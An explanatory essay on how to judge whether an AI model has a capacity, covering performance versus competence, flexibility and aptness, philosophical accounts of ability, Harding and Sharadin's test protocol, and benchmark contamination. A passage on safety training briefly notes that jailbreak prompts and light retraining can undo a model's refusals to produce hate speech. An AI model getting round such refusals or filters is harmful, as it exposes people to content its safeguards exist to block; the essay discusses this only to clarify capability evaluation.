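# When an AI system counts as having a capacity: flexibility, aptness and the limits of a single test

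## Passing a test and having a capacity

A capacity, also called an ability or capability, is something a system can do, as opposed to something it did on one occasion. People often say that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can reason, do arithmetic or work out what somebody else believes, usually because it passed a test. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how far passing a test supports such a claim. The question now matters in practice because people rely on AI systems for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

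Psychologists devised the false-belief test to find out whether young children can keep track of what another person believes. In one version, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he does not know the chocolate was moved. Language models have passed tests of this kind, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses Maxi's story to explain why a right answer is weak evidence that a model can keep track of beliefs. The model may have kept track of Maxi's belief, but it could also be repeating a story and answer from its training text. Or it may rely on a shortcut, such as always naming the place where the object started. It could also have guessed, since a random choice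 between two cupboards would be right half the time.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with, since coin flips would give ten right answers to such questions only about once in a thousand tries. Testing for memory and shortcuts requires changing the story, for example by giving the cupboards transparent doors. Maxi can now see the chocolate in the green cupboard, so a model that tracks what he knows should change its answer, while one that repeats the familiar story will still answer that he looks in the blue cupboard. Even then, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, the evidence remains indirect. Shortcuts can also be hard to spot in advance. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes a task in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well by checking whether the two sentences share words, and its score may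 drop to chance once the designers remove the overlap.

### Models, prompts and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted in training rather than on rules written by programmers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes this training. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "To be or not to", for example, it might give the highest probability to "be". Training adjusts the numbers to improve these predictions, over text that often runs to trillions of words. The model can then write by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers turn this "base model" into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

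A language model is first trained to predict words, but that goal does not fully describe what the model does, and its later training has other goals. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a model only predicts words and therefore cannot reason. To learn whether a trained model can do arithmetic, one mostly has to examine the trained model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is often the share that the model gets right. Few researchers care about those particular questions for their own sake. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) observes that a researcher who sees a model do well on a range of abstract puzzles will credit it with a general ability to reason, which goes well beyond those puzzles. This inference is justified only if the test measures the capacity it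 is said to measure, a property that psychologists call construct validity.

### Performance and competence

Performance is how well a system's observed behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the capacity to meet that standard under good conditions, whether or not it shows in performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language.

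A student who cannot solve equations scores 95 on an algebra exam because she has the answer key. Another student has solved hundreds of equations at home, but he panics in the exam and scores 40. An examiner who judged their competence only by their performance on the exam would be wrong about both students.

A model can pass a test without having the capacity being tested if its training text contained the questions or close relatives of them. This is called contamination, and it has the same effect as a stolen answer key. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because training sets are drawn from much of the internet. A model can also fail a test despite having the capacity, because something else gets in the way of a correct answer. Van Duijn and colleagues mention base models that cannot reply in the format a false-belief test demands, but may still give the correct ending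 of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. A child can fail the same test because she does not follow the wording of the question. Since neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive, performance is what Millière and Buckner call defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn.

The phrase "under good conditions" is vague. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

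Test scores can mislead even when nobody has seen the answers beforehand, because a system with a narrower capacity can score higher. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects the real measurements. But LOOK-UP can't give an answer for 2.5 seconds, a time missing from its table, while EQUATION returns about 31 metres. EQUATION's capacity is limited too, since it would do badly at predicting the fall of a feather.

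### Flexibility and aptness

LOOK-UP falls short because it lacks flexibility. A system is flexible when it succeeds across cases that are new to it and call for the same capacity. A second requirement is aptness, which means using a capacity successfully in the situations that call for it, including when nobody asks for it by name.

A student might do percentages on exams but never in shops. On paper she can find 30% of 80, or of any other number, however the teacher words the question. Then she sees a coat priced at 80 with a sign offering 30% off. She has 60 in her purse and leaves because she thinks the coat is too expensive, though it would have cost her 56. If a friend had told her to work out the discount, she would have done so in seconds. Her skill is flexible, at least across numbers and wordings, but she does not use it where it would help her.

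If the friend's hint had made no difference, the problem would instead be a limit on flexibility, because she could do the calculation on an exam sheet but not with a price tag. She walks out without the coat in both cases, so an onlooker needs the hint to tell them apart.

Her opposite works on a market stall and gives regular customers 10% off. He always remembers the discount without being prompted and gets the amount right. His method is to drop the final zero from the price, so 50 gives 5 and 200 gives 20. His aptness is complete within this narrow range, but he can't work out 10% off an item priced at 45, or a discount of 15%.

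Suppose every price a stallholder has handled ends in zero. His past sales fit the rule "take a tenth" and the rule "drop the last zero" equally well. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise the same kind of problem for language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, following Saul Kripke's interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein. A finite history of use does not determine one rule for future cases, so success on a fixed set of cases does not by itself establish that a model has grasped a meaning. More cases help if the rival rules give different answers on them, but more prices ending in zero would not help the stallholder's employer work out which rule he follows.

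Children's arithmetic provides evidence that skill in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,436 children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them did complex calculations effectively at work. Schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them could answer an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The economist Esther Duflo, a co-author, told MIT News that the schoolchildren did worse when they moved from abstract problems to concrete ones, and that "for the market kids, it's the opposite."

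The schoolchildren differ somewhat from the student in the shop because they had the market problem in front of them and still failed, using slow written methods and struggling to combine operations. This suggests limited flexibility more than a failure to notice that arithmetic was called for. The working children, who calculate all day because their trade requires it, better illustrate aptness. Saying without qualification that either group can or cannot do arithmetic would be misleading.

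Both conditions depend on which capacity is in question. As *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) puts it, a system that can use a map need not be able to make one, so success at finding routes is evidence only that the system can use a map. Similarly, a student who calculates percentages perfectly but cannot explain why the method works has not shown a lack of flexibility in calculating, because explaining is a different capacity.

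Demands for range and fit recur, under various names, in work on education, meaning and belief. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) draws on the education theorists Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, who want learners to apply their knowledge in a broad set of circumstances and to marshal their skills "wisely and appropriately". On Chen and colleagues' reading of Wittgenstein, a person understands the word "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding, roughly, as the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. In the debate over whether models have beliefs, Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) takes similar conditions from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, including uniformity and use. Uniformity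 requires a belief to occur across domains, and use requires it to guide behaviour. Use is a weaker demand than aptness, since a state can guide behaviour at the wrong moments.

### Descartes and Chomsky on language

In Part V of the *Discourse on the method* (1637), René Descartes described a test of speech that requires both range and fit. He treated much of the human body as a mechanism, comparing the heart's motion to a clock's, but he thought speech was different. He granted that a machine might utter words, even words that suited something done to its body. But he could not conceive of a machine that would, in the translation that Millière and Buckner quote, "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", which he thought even the dullest people could do. A device with only one well-timed reply fails this test because it cannot respond to whatever is said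 next, and so does a device that produces endless new sentences at random, because they don't answer what was said.

Chomsky revived the problem in the twentieth century. He described ordinary language use as not determined by fixed stimuli, often novel, and appropriate to the situation. Someone looking out at the rain may mention an umbrella, a holiday ten years ago, or dinner. Nothing about the rain determines which, yet listeners usually find the remark fitting. Chomsky and other linguists separated the question of how a finite mind can produce an unlimited number of sentences from the question of how people choose sentences that suit the occasion. A theory of computation can help to answer the first, but the second has been much harder to explain.

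Language models now converse on virtually any topic and pass short, controlled versions of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. This appears to be what Descartes thought inconceivable, but *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a paper under review, disputes that. It argues that a model produces output only when it receives input, and that its output suits the situation only because people have shaped the model to serve their purposes. The paper calls this "functional appropriateness" and applies the same argument to agents, which are models that software lets act over many steps, and even to a model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

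The argument is about freedom, and aptness does not require freedom. The student who notices the discount sign is also responding to a stimulus, and that doesn't make her calculation any worse. Aptness only rules out dependence on an instruction that names the skill. A model could therefore depend on its input in the way the paper describes and still use the right capacity for a situation. Whether models do so has to be tested by experiment.

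### Why the question matters

A test score records how a model did on questions chosen in advance, but users will ask it different ones. Suppose a model correctly answers an exam question about two drugs that are dangerous in combination. A doctor then asks it to tidy up a discharge letter for a patient who takes both. The exam mark is weak evidence that the model would recognise the danger with different drugs or different wording (flexibility), or that it would mention the danger when the doctor asked only for a tidier letter (aptness).

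People who trust a system do not always check its answers, which raises the stakes of misjudging what it can do. *Semantic Deception* (2025) warns that those who wrongly assume a model reasons may overestimate its reliability in high-stakes decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to have more confidence in a machine's answer than in one's own or another person's, makes this worse. The warning is sound even if one rejects the paper's view that language models lack genuine reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that a system's limits often come to light only after a failure with real consequences, and they cite errors in healthcare and legal decision-making.

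Evaluators also use capability tests to estimate risks, predict what future models will do and provide assurance that a system is safe, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). For these uses, mistakes in either direction are dangerous. Evaluators who credit a model with a protective skill that it shows only on familiar questions will rely on a safeguard that fails on unfamiliar ones. If they take a failed test as proof that a model lacks a harmful skill, they may clear a system that has the skill but failed because of the test's format.

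How much each of the two conditions matters depends on the case. A model that is supposed to catch its own errors has to do so without a reminder, so aptness is essential. For a skill that a malicious user could exploit, success on request is enough to cause concern, because the user will ask for it.

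## Ability as reliable success when a system tries

Philosophers were trying to define ability long before AI models existed, mostly because of a dispute about free will. If the past fixes everything that people do, it is hard to see how anyone could have acted differently. David Hume answered in 1748 that liberty is only a power of acting or not acting as one wills, so a person who would move if she chose to is free to move. G. E. Moore developed the idea in 1912, and philosophers now call it the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states it as the view that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

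The conditional analysis fits many ordinary cases. An uninjured swallow can fly and a penguin can't, because only the swallow would fly if it tried. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2023) gives the example of Sylvia, a philosophy professor in the middle of a talk. She can take off her shoes and leave the room, though she is extremely unlikely to. The conditional analysis gets this right because it depends only on what would happen if she tried, whereas an account that tied ability to how likely she was to leave would get it wrong.

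### A missed putt and a bowl of sweets

In J. L. Austin's 1956 counterexample, a good golfer tries to hole a short putt and misses. It is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, since she did try, yet most people would still say that she could have. So it seems that someone can have an ability and still fail when she tries to use it.

A defender of the analysis can reply that there are two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, meaning that she has everything she needs to serve at that moment. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept her general ability to hole putts like it. The reply works, but it provides no analysis of general ability, which is what people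 usually mean when they say that a model can do arithmetic.

One could instead say that a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried, provided nothing interfered. The philosopher Romy Jaster, in *Agents' Abilities* (2020), gives two reasons why this fails. First, nobody can list everything that might interfere with swimming, from cramp to a crowded pool. Without a list, "nothing interferes" comes close to meaning "nothing stops her from succeeding", which would give everyone every ability. Second, two darts players might each hit the bull's eye in seven cases out of ten but never miss in the same circumstances. Both have the ability, yet no single description of good conditions fits both. The definition of competence has the same problem because it also relies on "good conditions".

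Keith Lehrer raised the opposite objection in 1968, arguing that the conditional can be true when the ability is missing. He imagined being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red ones, which he can't bring himself to touch, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take a red one, he would have taken it. But he is unable to choose it, so he is unable to take it.

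Jaster prefers the example of a patient in a coma, who can't form any intention, because one can argue about whether a person with a phobia could try. To work out what would happen if the patient tried to raise her arm, we imagine the situation in which she tries that is otherwise most like the actual one. She is awake in that situation, so her arm goes up, and the conditional analysis wrongly implies that she has the ability to raise it now.

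### Lucky successes

Other accounts treat ability as a kind of possibility. In the simplest version, someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one possible situation that shares the relevant facts with the actual one. Anthony Kenny objected to this in 1975 using the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. The hit was possible, since it happened, but the player still lacks the ability to hit the bullseye.

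Kenny also described a person with a pack of cards who can pick out, on request, a card that is either red or black, but can't pick out a red card or a black card on request. This is awkward for the possibility account because in any situation where she picks a red or black card, she either picks a red card or picks a black card. The account therefore wrongly implies that she has at least one of the two narrower abilities.

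Mandelkern argues that even a lucky success shows a specific ability, such as the ability to hit the bullseye with this throw at this time. His example is Susie, an uncoordinated five-year-old about to throw a dart. It sounds very strange to say that she might hit the bullseye but can't, which suggests that if she tries and hits it, she was able to. He also thinks everyone will agree that a single success does not establish a general ability. The dispute over lucky successes therefore matters little for testing models, since one right answer to a hard sum is not enough to show that a model can do such sums.

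In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert distinguishes two ways in which an able person's success is reliable. The person has control over what she does in her actual circumstances, which rules out luck, and she can also do it in a variety of other circumstances. A tennis player who serves superbly, but only on windless days with no distractions, has control but can serve well in only a narrow range of circumstances.

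### Success in a large enough share of situations

Jaster's own proposal, the success view, replaces "would succeed if she tried" with a proportion. A person has an ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. What counts is therefore a ratio, which Jaster calls the modal success rate:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which she intends to do it and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends to do it)

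This version is simplified, since Jaster thinks some situations should carry more weight than others, but it handles the examples. If the golfer would hole the putt in 95 of 100 relevant situations, her actual miss is one of the other five and she keeps her ability. Kenny's darts player has a success rate close to zero despite his one hit. The card picker gets a red card about half the time, which is less than people normally expect from someone who can pick a red card on request. If the coma is among the facts held fixed, the patient doesn't intend to raise her arm in any of the situations, so there is no ratio to calculate. Jaster therefore adds the requirement that the agent has the intention in at least some of the relevant situations.

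The relevant situations depend on the speaker's interests. Someone looking for a doubles partner right now considers only situations in which the tennis player has no racquet, and she never serves in those. Someone choosing a team for the summer also considers situations in which she has one. Jaster's single formula therefore covers both specific and general abilities. The required proportion also varies, and a success rate that would make someone a good darts player would be too low for a surgeon.

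Jaster distinguishes the modal success rate from a track record, which is the share of actual attempts that succeeded. A benchmark score is a track record, and it is evidence about the modal success rate to the extent that the test questions resemble the others the model might face. Anyone who applies the success view to a model has to choose the relevant situations and the pass mark, because the view specifies neither.

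### Kevin and his vases

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. The encyclopedia uses the word "ability" only for agents, so language models would have no abilities in this sense if they are not agents. Harding and Sharadin think this does not matter, since people say that certain enzymes are not able to digest fibrous proteins without thinking enzymes are agents.

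Harding and Sharadin begin with a deliberately naive procedure, which is to ask a model one question under one set of conditions and credit it with the capability if it answers correctly. They illustrate the problem with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he is handed one forgery and calls it a forgery, he could have been guessing, so a better test would use many vases. They call this requirement reliability. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability.

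An imaginary model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. For any answer that a language model has ever given, UNIFORM has some chance of giving the same answer to the same question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts. If one possible success were enough for an ability, UNIFORM would still count as able to do anything that a language model can do in text.

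Kevin may also fail despite having the ability, because he is distracted or the room is badly lit. An account of capability should therefore separate competence from performance and explain how an ability can stay the same while scores change. Model scores vary a good deal with test conditions. Researchers have raised them by putting worked examples in the prompt, by asking the model to reason step by step, and, on a set of abstract puzzles, by changing how the input text is split into tokens. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners have settled, without quite saying so, on a definition that allows for this variation, by which a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least one set of background conditions.

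They reject the definition because it omits a further requirement, which they call non-coincidence. Kevin might sort a hundred vases perfectly because he has seen them all before with their labels on. Or he might be picking out the battered vases, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries. In both cases he succeeds reliably without being able to detect forgeries. Similarly, researchers testing the causal reasoning of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found that it had largely memorised one of the standard datasets.

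Harding and Sharadin would, however, say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or if his rule of thumb gave the right answer for all vases. A success is coincidental only if the shortcut and the ability would give different results in some possible case.

### The definition, and what "trying" means

To meet all three requirements, Harding and Sharadin add to the practitioners' definition a condition about trying. On their version, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at doing X across the questions for X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

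The definition requires an operationalisation of X, which is a choice of questions and criteria for success to stand for X. For Kevin, this means deciding which vases to show him and how to score his verdicts. An evaluator who tests him only on Yuan dynasty vases can draw conclusions about Ming vases only if the two kinds are sufficiently alike. Background conditions are everything else about the test, such as the lighting and whether Kevin may pick up the vases. For a language model, they include the wording around the question and the method of choosing each word of the answer from the probabilities the model assigns.

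Harding and Sharadin refer to the clause about explanation as "trying", and they don't mean that the model has a will or makes an effort. They suggest a behavioural test for it. An output counts as directed at X if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to X.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to X.

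Suppose a model receives the question "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer to 58, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave it at 57. A model that behaves this way is trying to add, and in this case it also succeeds.

Now suppose that the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model again answers 57, which is the right sum. But replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so the output fails the first condition. A better explanation is that the model is repeating the number it was told to give. If so, changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 should change the output to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" in the original instruction should leave it at 57.

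In a variant from Harding and Sharadin, the model is instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60. A model that followed this instruction would give the correct sum, 57, about one time in eleven. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" doesn't change the sum, but the model would probably give a different number, so the output fails the second condition.

A model can also try and fail. One whose sums are always one too low would answer 56 to the original question and 57 when 24 replaces 23. Its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, and all of them would be wrong.

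To apply the first condition, an evaluator has to choose relevant changes that also change the correct answer. Changing the question to "What is 24 + 33?" alters both numbers, but a perfect adder would still answer 57 and would seem to fail. The two conditions are also too easy to meet. A model that multiplied would answer 782 to the original question and 816 after the change from 23 to 24, and rewording might not affect its answers either, so it would count as trying to add. Harding and Sharadin's definition avoids this result because it depends on the best explanation, and multiplication explains those answers better than addition does. In practice, an evaluator has to think of the rival explanations and find inputs for which they predict different answers.

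### From the definition to a test

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Fix an operationalisation and produce many questions for the capability.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every question to the model and collect the outputs.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the capability, with a test fixed in advance, and throw away the outputs that are not.
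5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it succeeds reliably on the questions where it tried. Conclude that it lacks the ability if there is no such set.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model 100 addition questions under one set of conditions. According to the test in step 4, the model tries on 40 of them and gets 38 of those right. On the other 60, it changes the subject or gives numbers unrelated to the question. An ordinary benchmark would score the model at 38%. The protocol discards the 60, which leaves a success rate of 95% and suggests that the model is able to add but seldom uses that ability.

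Harding and Sharadin hold that the evidence for an ability gets better as the model tries on more questions, and they are wary of ability claims when it tries on only a very narrow range. In those cases they suggest looking at the model's internal states as well as its answers. The 95% is therefore much better evidence if the 40 questions include long and short numbers, with and without carrying, than if they are all sums of single digits.

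Another reason to look at the discarded questions is that some may be ones the model lacked the ability to answer. A model that can't do a hard sum may guess one answer to "23,847 + 98,664" and another when the question uses the word "plus". Because an irrelevant change altered the output, the protocol records that the model was not trying and drops the question. Leaving out such failures would make the success rate on the remaining questions too high. An evaluator can partly guard against this by reporting what kinds of question the protocol removed.

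The figure of 40 in 100 measures the model's propensity to add when asked. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting propensity when people want to know how often a model will do something in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities need separate treatment because more of a capability always helps performance, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. There is a separate dispute about whether rare use should also count against the ability itself.

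### When a model cannot try

The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain several things developers do. Worked examples in a prompt help get a model to attempt the intended task instead of something else. On Harding and Sharadin's account, asking a model to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it tries, without affecting whether it tries.

Developers train chatbots on human preferences so that they refuse harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech. This safety training mainly reduces how often the model tries to produce such content. Harding and Sharadin argue that the model usually keeps the capability and would still succeed if it tried, since a little further training can undo the refusals and jailbreak prompts can get around them.

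But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech. We would naturally say that it had lost the ability. As in Lehrer's bowl of sweets example, though, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and by the definition it would then have kept the ability.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and hold in reserve a repair from a 2017 paper by Mandelkern and colleagues. On this version, someone is able to do X if there is some action practically available to her such that, if she tried to do it, she would do X. For the man with the aversion, no available action leads to his taking a red sweet. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the repair does not escape Lehrer's objection. A related objection, in the encyclopedia entry, is that "practically available" is itself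 a notion of ability, so the analysis uses part of what it was meant to explain.

For models that only produce text, Harding and Sharadin measure how available an action is by the probability that the model will produce an output that counts as doing it. Philosophers of human action have no such measure. It replaces the suspect notion with a number, but it also makes availability a matter of degree. Language models ordinarily give every token at least a tiny probability, so training would push the probability of a hateful paragraph towards zero without reaching it. Using the measure therefore still requires a decision about how improbable an output must be before the ability is gone. Harding and Sharadin already accept something similar about reliability. A model should succeed at adding most of the time, but people may worry if there is any situation in which it succeeds at producing hate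 speech.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* adopts the short form of this account's definition, "would reliably succeed if it tried", which has the same difficulty with systems that cannot try. That is the case that matters to evaluators who want to certify that a dangerous ability is absent.

### Choosing which changes are relevant

Before running the behavioural test, the evaluator must judge which changes are relevant. Harding and Sharadin count only changes that the model could encounter where people will use it. If all its users write in English, a changed answer to a French translation of the question should not count against the model. The operationalisation should also match the setting, so the test for a model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies should include many such reviews. The same model may therefore have an ability for one purpose and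 lack it for another.

They concede that the judgment can be hard. In translation, any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves the second condition with nothing to test. When an evaluator rewords a question in case the model has memorised it, there is no clear threshold for how different the wording must be. Fixing the test in advance, as step 4 requires, stops evaluators from choosing convenient changes after seeing the results, but it can't ensure that they choose well.

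*Position* (2025) argues more broadly that evaluators have a great deal of freedom here. Some statistical methods report a model's average performance, while others estimate its mastery of a set of skills that researchers specify, so their results are not directly comparable. The paper proposes an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state and justify what a higher score is supposed to mean. This would help in the case of the hypothetical adder, where one evaluator could publish 38% and another 95% from the same 100 outputs. A reader who saw only the numbers would think the evaluators disagreed about the facts.

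### Two capacities with the same behaviour

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that no behavioural test can separate two capacities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, and they suspect that many capacities of interest to philosophers are of this kind. Their example is understanding meaning as against mere sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. No further questions could distinguish the two if both would lead to the same answer every time.

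In such cases, they suggest examining the computation inside the model that leads to the answer. The findings can be used in more than one way. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two ideas of what a capability is. On the domain conception, a model *f* has a capability over a specified set of inputs *A* when *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g*, where *g* is a function that does the job, such as addition. The model has to give approximately the right outputs for the inputs in *A*, but how it gets them does not matter.

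On the internal conception, a capability is something like a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. A model would then be capable of addition if any part of it could add, regardless of when or whether that part is active. A model can have a capability on one conception but not the other. If it had memorised all sums of two-digit numbers, it would have the capability over those inputs on the other conception, but might contain no circuit that adds. A model with an addition circuit that never switched on would have the capability only in the internal sense and would get its sums wrong.

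Harding and Sharadin can accommodate much of what makes the domain conception attractive. They imagine Kevin working for an auctioneer who deals only in vases that Kevin has seen before. Kevin does this job well, and they say that he has a specific ability in that environment although he lacks the general one. A specific ability may be enough for someone who needs a model only for a fixed and familiar set of inputs. Evidence about the model's internals is most useful when the inputs will change, as the stallholder's would if his prices stopped ending in zero.

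### Where the model ends

The neural network at the core of a chatbot only scores possible next tokens. Other software splits the user's text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A commercial product usually has more components, such as hidden instructions placed before the user's first message and filters that block some outputs.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core network and treat everything else as background conditions, though they regard this as largely a matter of convention. They suggest that anything that stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model, and that whatever evaluators vary belongs to the conditions. They add that when the surrounding software becomes especially complex, it seems right to count the network and software together as a new model.

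Suppose a content filter blocked every harmful output of a certain kind before any user saw it. Under this convention, the product as a whole would be unable to produce such outputs. The model inside it would keep its general ability and lack only the ability to exercise it in that product, much as a person keeps the general ability to break a vase when the vase is wrapped in thick padding. If the model were later released without the filter, its ability would matter again.

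The choice of boundary can also decide whether a model gets credit for an ability. Suppose a model can't add eight-digit numbers by itself but can send them to a calculator and report the result. The definition requires success under some background conditions, so the model itself has the ability if the calculator counts as one of those conditions. If the calculator counts as part of the system, the ability belongs to the model and calculator together. Philosophers similarly distinguish a person's narrow abilities, which depend only on her internal constitution, from her wide abilities, which also depend on her surroundings. Harding and Sharadin's remark about complex software favours crediting the combination, but they do not say how complex the software has to be, so it is unclear whether the remark covers something as simple as a calculator.

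Prompts raise the same issue when evaluators compare models. Harding and Sharadin think it is unfair to give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. HELM, a large comparison of language models published in 2022, had kept the prompts the same on the ground that prompting is something users do. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is different from what people can do with it.

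Their approach needs a safeguard against prompts that supply the answer or the method. If the prompt contains the answer and the model copies it, the condition about trying rules the case out, as it did with "output 57". A prompt that contains a method is harder to rule out. If a model follows written instructions for long addition, its answers will change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying, and under the definition the ability counts as the model's own.

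Recent systems for AI agents depend heavily on written methods of this sort. In *Phronix* (2026), models draw on a store of skills written during earlier runs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, reached 91% and 87% with a store produced by their own family of models, and a run that starts with a stored skill needs about a fifth as many attempts as one that starts without. The skills transfer less well to other families, apparently because each one also reflects the style of instruction that suits the model it was written for. The same model should not be expected to get the same results without the store, so a claim about what it can do has to mention the store.

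## Flexibility: success on new cases that call for the same capacity

One can measure flexibility with Jaster's modal success rate, leaving out the cases that are already familiar to the system:

flexibility = (new, relevant cases in which the system tries and succeeds) ÷ (new, relevant cases in which it tries)

A system is flexible in its use of a capacity if this ratio is high enough across both the cases that arise and those that could. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise says that robust behaviour has to hold up in possible circumstances that the system may never meet. Nobody can check all the possible cases, so a tester has to decide which are new and which are relevant, and then test a sample.

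### What makes a case new, and what makes it relevant

Novelty depends on the system's history, so a question can be new to one model and familiar to another. Suppose a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call then costs $31. A question about this call could be new to a model in several ways:

- The question does not appear in the model's training text, though many like it may.
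- The wording is different. The call becomes an hour's parking, or the question is in Danish, and the answer is still 31.
- The structure is different. The question gives the price as $31 and asks how long the call lasted.
- The question is harder. The price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which adds a step and makes the answer $24.

A question written this morning isn't in any existing model's training text, but answering it takes little flexibility if it only changes 60 minutes to 70 in a familiar question.

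It is hard to show that a case was absent from a model's training text, because the text is vast and developers often keep it private. To get new cases, researchers can write questions after the model's training has ended or have a program generate them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems with more than 90 trillion possible solution patterns, not counting changes to names and numbers. Researchers can also train a small model themselves and hold back part of the data. Yetman describes Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. When its makers removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data and tested it on the full range, 99.98% of its moves were legal, so it could not have copied them all from games it had seen.

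Contaminated tests can make a model look far more capable than it is. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap. Fodor adds that changing the numbers in a question doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model can learn the form of a type of question as well as the answers. By contrast, AI systems have now solved some open problems in mathematics, which had no known answers to memorise.

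A case is relevant if the capacity being tested, together with what the system can already do, is enough to deal with it. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied how well a skill carries over from one language to another. They chose mathematics because its answers, unlike those to some medical questions, don't depend on local practice. Native speakers put the same word problems into 15 languages, changing currencies and units but keeping the steps of reasoning.

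A model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. The differences between languages appeared more in the later steps of the solutions than in the initial reading of the problem, which is evidence against the idea that the models did worse in Marathi only because they read it badly. If that were the only reason, we could learn little about their mathematics from the weaker results.

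### Too close or too far

New test cases are hard to choose because a system may be able to answer a case close to its training from memory, while a case far from its training may test a different capacity.

A system can answer a new case from memory without having stored an exact copy of it. Yetman discusses a translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters in them. It has learned that "kitten" is *chaton* in French. When it receives "kitty" for the first time, it finds the same pairs "ki", "it" and "tt", and correctly answers *chaton*. The program doesn't need to understand the word to do this, and it would presumably give the same answer for "kit", meaning a set of tools.

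*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses cases that are far from the familiar ones. It takes ordinary school problems and gives the signs for the four operations new meanings, which change from problem to problem. The prompt explains each new meaning. The plus sign might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2", so that 7 + 5 makes 10. No model could have memorised the answers. But a child who is good at addition might fail because she keeps adding in the usual way, so failure is weak evidence that a model can't add. It may only show that the model has difficulty following an unfamiliar definition.

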